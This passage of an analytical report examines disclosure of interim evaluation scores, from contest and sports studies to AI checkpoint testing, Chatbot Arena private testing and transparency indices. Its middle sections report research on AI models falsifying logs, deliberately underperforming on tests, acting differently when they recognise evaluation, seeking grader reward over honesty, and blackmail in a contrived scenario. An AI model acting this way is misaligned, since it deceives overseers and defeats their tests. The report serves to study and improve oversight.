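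Ratings produce more excellent designs only if the improvement in quality outweighs the drop in entries. Suppose a contest without ratings attracts 100 entries, ten of them excellent. If ratings cut the number of entries to 80, the sponsor gets more excellent designs only if more than 12.5% of those 80 are excellent. Gross describes the effect on high-quality output as ambiguous, then estimates what each entry costs a designer and simulates other feedback policies. The simulations suggest a net gain, but they rest on records of ordinary contests, where sponsors who rate many entries may also write clearer instructions or attract better designers.

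*Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* reports a field experiment with six logo contests, each posted online for a week. Designers received daily feedback that closely matched the final quality ratings, random feedback, or none. Accurate feedback was associated with more participation and better entries on average. But with six contests divided among three treatments, a single product that designers happened to like could change the result.

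In logo contests, a designer may learn from a rating both that someone else is ahead and that something is wrong with the work itself, such as the colours. Bidders in Abu Dhabi and students drawing random innovations at Purdue could learn only about their chances of winning.

### Rank and risk in sport

Effort and especially risk-taking are hard to observe in most sports, but weightlifters must declare a weight before they try to lift it, so researchers can compare what they attempted with what they achieved. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero used this to study professionals competing for large rewards, and found that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking increased from first place to sixth, then decreased towards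 the bottom of the ranking. Athletes also tended to underperform when they were close to the top.

The pattern makes sense because a lifter in fourth place who tries for a medal and fails may still finish fourth, and so risks little by trying. A lifter in fifteenth place might need an impossible weight to reach the medals, while a safe lift protects a respectable total. But lifters in different positions also differ in ability and experience. Because all of them can see the ranking, the records show how risk varies with rank but not how the same athletes would behave if officials kept the ranking secret.

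Other sporting records don't show such strategic behaviour. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studies professional teams that meet in two stages and know the first score before the second stage begins. Theory suggested that leading teams would benefit from their advantage or sabotage their opponents to protect it, and that trailing teams would gamble because they had little to lose. The data supported none of these predictions.

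The evidence on half-time scores is similarly mixed. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?* (2011), Berger and Pope compared basketball teams that were one point behind at half-time with teams that were one point ahead. Such teams should be almost equally good, and the one in front should win slightly more often. In more than 18,000 professional games, the teams one point behind won more often than those ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected. Berger and Pope concluded that being slightly behind motivates people.

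A later study mostly failed to replicate this result. In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023) found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it only in men's professional games from the years that Berger and Pope had studied. They found no significant effect in men's professional games from other years, or in college or women's professional games. The original finding may have been mostly chance, and any true effect is probably small. Both teams always know the half-time score, so neither study tests what would happen if it were hidden.

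Boxing and mixed martial arts could provide a test of revealing interim scores, because judges' scores are usually secret until the end of a bout. Under open scoring, officials announce them earlier. In the World Boxing Council's version, they do so after the fourth and eighth rounds, and Kansas has allowed mixed martial arts promoters to show scores after every round since 2020. Supporters argue that a losing fighter will know in time to attack, while opponents argue that a fighter safely ahead will avoid contact, and both effects can occur in the same bout.

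Stories about particular fights can't settle whether open scoring changes how fighters fight, because nobody knows how a fighter who coasted through the last round would have fought without hearing the scores. A good test would compare late attacks, knockouts and changes of lead in similar bouts with and without open scoring. It would also need to track how the judges score, because a judge who hears a crowd boo the early scores might give the next close round to the other fighter. The scorecards could then show a comeback even if neither fighter had changed tactics.

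### Where the findings agree and conflict

| Study | Those ahead | Those behind | Contest as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Barely reacted to the gap | Stopped more often as the gap grew | Similar bids under four kinds of feedback |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Similar scores | More mistakes, almost no quitting | No significant change |
| Delfgaauw and colleagues | Too few to judge | No response if far behind | No average effect |
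| Clochard and colleagues | Improved | Improved | About 10 more points out of 160 |
| Lemus and Marshall, simulations | Strong teams stayed longer | Weak teams left earlier | 21% more submissions |
| Hudja and colleagues | Eased off | Kept drawing more often than leaders | 11% fewer draws |
| Genakos and Pagliero | Underperformed near the top | Took more risks if just behind | No comparison with hidden ranks |

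The size of the gap matters in most of these studies. People who are close to winning tend to work harder or take risks, while people far behind often don't, which agrees with the tournament models. Those models also predict that a wide gap discourages the leader as much as the follower, but the evidence for this is much less consistent. Leaders eased off at Purdue but not in Lyon, and the bidders in Abu Dhabi who were ahead hardly changed their behaviour.

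Whether followers leave seems to depend on how much they save by leaving. Lemus and Marshall estimate that a submission on Kaggle cost an average of $171 in time and effort, so a team with little chance of winning could save a lot by stopping. A bidder in Abu Dhabi who stopped kept the remaining money. A student in Lyon who stopped adding numbers still had to stay in the room and gained only the chance to read the newspaper.

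The findings differ most on whether showing rivals' scores raises or lowers total output. In the comparisons where contestants always knew their own scores, the estimates range from 11% fewer draws at Purdue to 21% more submissions in the Kaggle simulations, with no clear change in Lyon. Results are more favorable when contestants learn their own scores or get advice on their work, although the largest gain comes from the Illinois contests, where the leaderboard showed both their own scores and their rivals'.

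## Experiments on models: what a checkpoint score shows and what reusing it does

A checkpoint's score can become outdated within days, because it describes a version of the model that training will soon replace. Disclosing the score is useful only if it predicts something about the finished model and stays accurate once engineers start using it to steer the run. Experiments on checkpoints can test both conditions, though they provide only indirect evidence about what developers decide.

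### Predicting the finished model

Some parts of training are predictable. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues (2026) found that one main direction of change in a model's weights accounts for most of what reinforcement learning adds to its reasoning. The weights move along that direction in a roughly straight line, so the researchers could estimate the final weights by extending the line from a short early stretch of training. They checked the pattern in 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Their method was up to 2.5 times faster than full training and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

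A developer could use this method to build a rough preview of the day-90 model well before day 90, then test it for danger. But small errors matter near a threshold. If the finished model would solve 62 hacking tasks and the preview performed 96% as well, the preview would solve between 59 and 60, just under the threshold of 60 in the invented run. The method also predicts reasoning performance, which may change more smoothly during training than a tendency to deceive.

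Some behaviour appears only late in training. Koller (2026) studied why models' written reasoning sometimes drifts into strange or seemingly nonsensical language in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. This happened when reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems that its base version could not be prompted to solve. Koller also proved that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning does not. A test at the end of fine-tuning might therefore find readable reasoning, but a safety plan that relied on reading it could fail during later reinforcement learning.

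Other behaviour fades, or gets worse, between the last checkpoint and the release. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares the released o3 model with a late checkpoint from a stage that trained only its capabilities. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a scenario, beyond what the scenario itself describes. Two of the tests gave opposite results:

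| Test | Version | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | Late checkpoint | 54.9% | 95.2% |
| | Released o3 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | Late checkpoint | 23.5% | 1.7% |
| | Released o3 | 54.5% | 10.8% |

The released model almost never falsified logs, but it deliberately underperformed about six times as often as the checkpoint. Someone who had seen only the checkpoint's results would have worried about falsified logs and not about deliberate underperformance.

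An earlier checkpoint may be more informative than the released model. OpenAI did not know whether the released model had learned to act well for the right reasons in the log test or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. If it had only stopped writing, the checkpoint would be more informative to study, which is why Apollo wants assessors to examine the training run. Either way, a recipient needs to know which checkpoint produced a score, what training remains, and whether anyone will repeat the test afterwards.

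Predicting how the next model will behave is harder still. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations as the organisation's second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". That is a problem for quarterly reporting, which relies mainly on the last model as evidence about the next one.

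### Models that recognise a test

During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. The difference between an early score and a late one therefore partly reflects how often the model noticed the test.

A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning before it acted. Removing its remarks about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test with the original remarks left in would have missed almost half of the misbehaviour that appeared without them.

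The effect doesn't always go that way. In another OpenAI test, the model filled in a private survey and then gave a safety board a copy, which the model could falsify. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model may recognise a test and still misjudge what the testers want.

Correcting for test recognition is difficult because a model may not mention it. According to Apollo, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. A model's wording can also change during training, as when o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review, so a keyword search designed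 on an early checkpoint would probably have missed them.

A model might also consider how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later. In their examples, the goals the model tried to protect seemed to match what its developers wanted. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, and its developers, seeing a good interim result, would then leave those goals alone.

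### Choosing among many checkpoints

Even a test that the model can't recognise becomes less reliable when a company uses it to choose a checkpoint. If a company gives a 500-question test to 20 checkpoints that would each answer 90% of all such questions correctly, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the checkpoint with the highest score will, by chance, look about 2.5 points better than it is on average.

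Checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the exaggeration. The table shows the average exaggeration when the checkpoints' errors are independent and when their correlation is 0.75.

| Checkpoints tested | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |

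A difference of a point or two rarely matters for a product, but it can decide whether a model meets a safety threshold. Suppose a checkpoint's true success rate on the hacking tasks is 62%, and the company needs a score of 60 or less on a 100-task test. The checkpoint has about a 38% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests five such checkpoints with independent errors and releases whichever scores lowest, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. This can happen without any cheating if the staff believe that the lowest-scoring checkpoint is the safest.

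If a developer must respond to every alarm, testing more often makes it more likely to respond to a false one. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that has stopped a training run because of a false alarm may take the next alarm less seriously.

The usual remedy is to make each check stricter. Cutting the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks to about 5%, but each check is then more likely to miss a dangerous model. If a safe model solves 50% of the tasks and a dangerous one solves 62%, the chance that a 100-task test detects the dangerous one falls from about 78% to 43%.

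Repeating the test with new tasks after an alarm works better here. If the developer treats an alarm as real only when both tests trigger it, the chance of a false alarm over ten checks is about 2.5%, and each check still catches the dangerous model about 61% of the time. The second test takes time, so the developer would need to keep new tasks ready and perhaps tighten security while it waits.

### Limiting what repeated results reveal

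If the company uses each result to decide what to try next, as well as to choose among checkpoints, the test answers can gradually leak into the model. Blum and Hardt (2015) described an extreme version in *The Ladder*. Someone submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote on each question. With 200 random sheets and a 500-question test, the combined sheet would score about 64% on average without anyone reading the questions. It would still average 50% on new questions.

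Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so contestants can't learn from tiny differences. On entries from a real contest, the method produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. But its mathematical guarantee is weak for small tests. The possible error shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so for 500 questions it is more than 12 percentage points before the other terms in the formula are included.

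*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way for a developer with its own practice data to reuse test data held by a separate keeper. The keeper compares the model's scores on the two datasets. If they roughly agree, the developer gets back only the practice score and learns almost nothing about the test data. If they differ by more than a threshold, to which the keeper adds random noise, the developer gets a noisy version of the test score and uses up part of a fixed budget of such answers. In one demonstration, the labels were random, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. Ordinary reuse of the test data gave an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the new method correctly showed no improvement over chance.

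A simpler option is to tell the developer only whether the model passed. Ten pass-or-fail results can lead to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different models. Even if the developer ended up with the one whose score on the 500-question test was most inflated by luck, that score would be only about 4.4 points too high on average. But a pass-or-fail result gives no early warning and doesn't help engineers find the cause of a failure. Results that are more useful for repairing the model also make it easier to fit the model to the test.

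None of these methods quite suits a test for danger. The Ladder, for example, was built for contestants who want high scores, and it hides results that are no better than the last, but a regulator most needs to know when a model has become more dangerous. An assessor could give the developer limited feedback and share the full scores only with the regulator, though the developer's engineers would then have less to work with.

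In practice, ordinary reuse seems to do less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public leaderboard scores with final scores in more than 100 Kaggle contests. The two mostly agreed, and the paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had submitted entries repeatedly. One likely reason is that successive entries resemble each other, so their errors are correlated, as in the table above.

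The comparison of public and final Kaggle scores is good evidence that honest developers can reuse a large test many times without ruining it. It is less reassuring about tests for danger, which may contain only a hundred long tasks. The public and final data in a Kaggle contest also usually come from the same source, so the comparison would not reveal whether an entry that did well on both could still fail in the real world. The bigger concern with AI is a model that passes any test of a familiar kind but behaves differently in use.

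### When a model learns what its grader wants

Reinforcement learning can produce that kind of model. The model may learn the behaviour its developers wanted, or it may learn to work out what the grader (the program that scores its attempts) rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers wanted.

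The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, therefore trained different beliefs about the grader into two copies of a checkpoint. They fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then took the same test. The first copy would be more honest if the model followed its developers, and the second if it sought reward. The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model might have recognised a prompt stating these preferences as a test and acted accordingly.

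In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often checkpoints from o3's capability training broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
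| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error can't explain why the difference grew from 16 to 78 points. Some of that growth could still be due to chance in how the fine-tuning turned out. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward, but a recipient who saw only the right-hand pair of percentages would conclude that training had made the model more honest. When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%.

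Højmark and colleagues also ran a broader comparison using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders, and, as a control, invented EU laws. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the late checkpoint favored the grader more than the early one did, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Preferences among the other three authorities changed much less, which suggests that the late checkpoint wasn't simply better at learning from the documents. The trend was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

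The researchers checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. It usually identified the right authority, but it worked less well for a model trained to please users. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

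The o3 results don't show how the released o3 behaved, because they come from one training run before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so finding no effect on a new model could mean that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't work. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This result has the same ambiguity, and it may be because Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3.

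If the finding holds more widely, it limits what a developer can achieve by responding to a bad score. Suppose a checkpoint does badly on honesty, and the engineers add rewards for honesty. A reward-seeking model would learn that honesty is rewarded in situations that resemble the new training tasks, and its next score would improve, but it might still lie where it didn't expect to be graded. Training a model against the monitors that watch its reasoning carries a similar risk. OpenAI warns that the model may simply get better at avoiding detection.

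Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measurement as an early warning. A sudden increase in grader-following partway through a run could show that the grader has started to reward something its developers didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that this would work during a real run. Repeating the measurement often would also take a lot of compute, since each one requires fine-tuning several new copies of the model.

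### Why such traits spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework could help measure one such pressure, the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

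Suppose a company can run 10,000 training attempts and divides them evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the limit falls to 100. The general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward on all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Variety therefore weakens the narrow tricks, so they compete less with the general habit. Variety also favours desirable general habits, such as reading the instructions carefully.

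The outcome of training also depends on the model's starting point. In the toy model, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can still take over, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on the model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a habit that is already common gets more chances to earn rewards and so becomes more common.

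If this is right, the end of fine-tuning is a particularly useful time to test for unwanted habits, because a small difference then may become a large one later. Going back at that point also requires fairly little retraining. A score alone would still be a poor forecast, since the recipient would also need to know how varied the remaining training will be and what it will reward. Toy models leave out most of what happens in a large run, so for now they are more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting how much a trait will grow.

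### Rolling back until the alarm stops

A developer that can return to an earlier checkpoint can keep retraining from it until an evaluation gives the result the developer wants. In *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the safety organisation SaferAI objects to handling thresholds this way, where a test sets off an alarm and the developer restarts from the last checkpoint with a different mix of data, repeating this until the alarm stops.

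SaferAI gives two reasons why this might not make the model safer. First, changes late in training tend to be shallow, so the model may keep the underlying ability. Second, a developer that makes the smallest change needed to pass is in effect selecting training methods that get models to pass. The resulting model could be just below every threshold, which might be more dangerous overall than being slightly above one of them. It could also show less ability in tests than in real use, perhaps because it is deceptive.

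By restarting, the developer could get a score of 60 or less through luck alone. If each restart produced a model with the same true success rate of 62% on the hacking tasks, this would take fewer than three attempts on average. Repeating the last 12 days of the invented run each time would be expensive, but a developer trying to save a launch might pay for it.

Some evidence suggests that obvious repairs fail. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated unwanted behaviour in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Much of the behaviour came from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the fine-tuning data left the behaviour in place, while keeping them and having another model write the answers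 got rid of it. An engineer who only deleted suspicious examples could do so several times without removing the cause.

Other repairs do seem to address the cause. Ai2's *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026) describes work by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Its researchers predicted how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. So a responsible developer should sometimes roll back. An outsider who sees only that the score fell from 65 to 58 can't tell a repair like this from a restart that happened to score lower.

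A held-back test, a second set of tasks that the developer has never seen and the assessor rarely uses, can help show whether a repair is real. If it is, the model should do worse at hacking on both sets. If the engineers have only fitted the model to the familiar tasks, its score on the new ones should stay high. The sets need to be large. With scores around 50%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between two sets of 100 tasks, compared with about four points between two sets of 1,000. A model that recognises both sets as tests may also do equally badly on both, so the assessor should vary their form as well as their content.

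The other safeguard is a decision log, like the one in Apollo's proposed process reviews, if it records every failed test and restart. A score of 58 on the first attempt is much better evidence of safety than a score of 58 on the fifth, and without the log nobody outside the team would know which attempt produced the score.

Published results rarely contain enough detail for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Reuel and colleagues want evaluators to report how they used held-back data and how they checked whether models gamed the test or recognised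 that they were being tested. The paper leaves commitments made before a test and fixes made during it to separate records such as preregistrations, which are dated plans that researchers file before they see any results.

For a training run, the most useful entry in such a record would be the one written before the test. On day 81 of the invented run, the team could write down which score would make it stop, what it would change first, and how many restarts it would allow. An assessor who read that entry on day 82 would know whether the team was following its plan or had made a new one to fit a score of 55.

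## How developers respond to public leaderboards and transparency ratings

AI developers often see public scores of their own work, and records of what they did next are the nearest thing to field evidence on how they respond to evaluations. A developer with a bad score can change the model, change what it publishes about the model, or submit a different version for scoring. Suppose the company in the invented run had to post its hacking score publicly and wanted a number well below 55. It could retrain the model, which is the only one of these responses that could make the released model safer. It could also publish results only for the harder tasks, or submit the day-70 checkpoint, which solved 31, and release the later one.

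These records have no comparison group of similar developers who received no scores. They also mostly measure popularity or openness, not danger.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength π and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as π_A / (π_A + π_B). Developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and get the results privately. This is interim disclosure because the developer learns the score while it can still change the model or pick another version.

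*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private entries, the researchers collected match-ups from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and none to university laboratories. Some attributions may be wrong, since models can misidentify themselves. Meta was also preparing to launch Llama 4 during this period, so the gap between the number of versions it tested and the number its rivals tested may have been wider than usual.

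A developer that tests many versions of a model can publish only the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues ran two small tests of this on the live site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be due to chance and is well within the margin of error. The 38-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer one version. Choosing that version could be good for customers. But an outsider who sees only the winning score can't tell whether a developer got better at training models or tested more candidates.

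Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. The leaderboard's operators, LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the released version to the site, which they could do because anyone could download its weights. An outsider would find it much harder to detect a substitution if the company released neither version's weights.

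### Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

Developers can also use what they learn from the leaderboard to change their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some companies entered more private versions than others, and the leaderboard showed some companies' models more often. Developers that hosted their own models could see every prompt sent to them, while those that used another host could request only a fifth of the data.

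Old prompts are useful preparation because visitors submit some of them again. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model judging the responses.

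| Training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the data more than doubled the model's win rate on prompts like those in the training set but did not improve its general knowledge. That fits the worry that a developer can raise a score without improving the model much, though it isn't conclusive, because a model can give more helpful answers without knowing more facts. The experiment also shows only what a developer could do. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do use the data this way, but they have no direct evidence of any company's training decisions.

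### The operators' reply and the later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so a higher ArenaHard score is not a gain in human votes. It also puts the share of data going to open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues report for open-weight and fully open-source models combined.

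LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. But in the same reply it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" this, so smaller developers may well not have known. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the investigation after noticing that the site seemed to show its model too rarely. According to LMArena, Cohere had nine private tests in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that four of Cohere's entries were part of their experiments.

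The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten versions. LMArena replies that the gain depends entirely on how different the versions are assumed to be, and estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, describes a similar check that used identical submissions. LMArena's figure therefore seems to measure luck alone, while the simulation's figure includes real differences between versions, so both could be about right.

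LMArena adds that the advantage from luck soon disappears as new visitors vote. How soon depends on whether the old votes still count. If old and new votes count equally, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point advantage only to about 7 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 30,000. New votes also don't show how many versions the developer tried. Willison criticised the operators' first public response for not addressing this point, since a company that can quietly drop its weaker entries has a strong incentive to submit dozens.

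LMArena has since changed its rules, but not in the way Singh and colleagues most wanted. An early revision marked scores as "provisional" if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 the site has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. The table compares the paper's recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

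| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers still get private results and can withdraw a model |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Show models with uncertain scores more often | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
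| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has also made it harder to do what Meta did. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, a developer that wants a score listed before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This rule, which the newer policy keeps, should discourage open substitution, but a developer can still test ten versions privately and truthfully confirm that it is releasing the tenth.

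### Three rounds of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their main AI model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the amount of computing power used in training, or whether it evaluates risks before release and publishes the results at launch. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to measure what companies shared and encourage them to share more.

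| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Seven companies, and researchers for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Companies rated in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) saw their draft scores and could contest them before publication. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a week for an initial response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points.

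Developers respond to an interim score when a better answer can still raise the final one. But they responded with explanations and disclosures, which take far less work than retraining a model. Part of the gain in scores may come from researchers correcting their own mistakes, since a company can gain a point by showing that it had already published the relevant information.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggested that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvement. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. However, the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, while in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which could include facts that had never been public. The increase is good evidence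 that some companies will disclose more if someone asks them detailed questions and publishes a score, but weaker evidence that a low score alone would have had the same effect.

The 2025 drop in scores is just as hard to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. The researchers added companies, including two from China, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies, partly because outsiders can't find unpublished facts and partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

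Comparing the same companies across years removes one of these problems. Nine companies were scored in both 2024 and 2025, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Six companies have been in all three rounds, and their average score rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Over that period, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Meta lost 23.

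### Whether companies fixed what scored badly

Individual answers are more informative than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting its training compute and energy use, even though its overall score was among the highest. Both companies stopped disclosing information they had previously provided, so stricter indicators can't explain the change.

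Companies have scored badly on training data in all three rounds of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose it. Google told them that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. A slightly higher score probably can't outweigh these risks. IBM, by contrast, sells mainly to businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy, so a high score helps it win customers.

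Security against theft of model weights is the clearest example of a gap that companies later filled. Wan and colleagues cite a separate study by Wang and colleagues, which checked promises that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping the promise on weight security. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The figures don't give a rate of improvement, because the two groups of companies differ. They also don't show that any company's security improved, because a company can earn the point by describing protections it already had.

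In 2025, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Readers need this information to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. The indicator for this disclosure was new, so only a later round can show whether companies respond to it.

### Ratings of safety policies

Safety ratings are more directly concerned with dangerous models, but they too rely heavily on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve their scores without developing new practices.

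Some companies instead weakened their promises when they revised their policies. Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. The ratings also reward written commitments. A company could raise its score by promising to appoint a chief risk officer, even if it never gave that person any power, or lower its score by deleting a promise it had never intended to keep.

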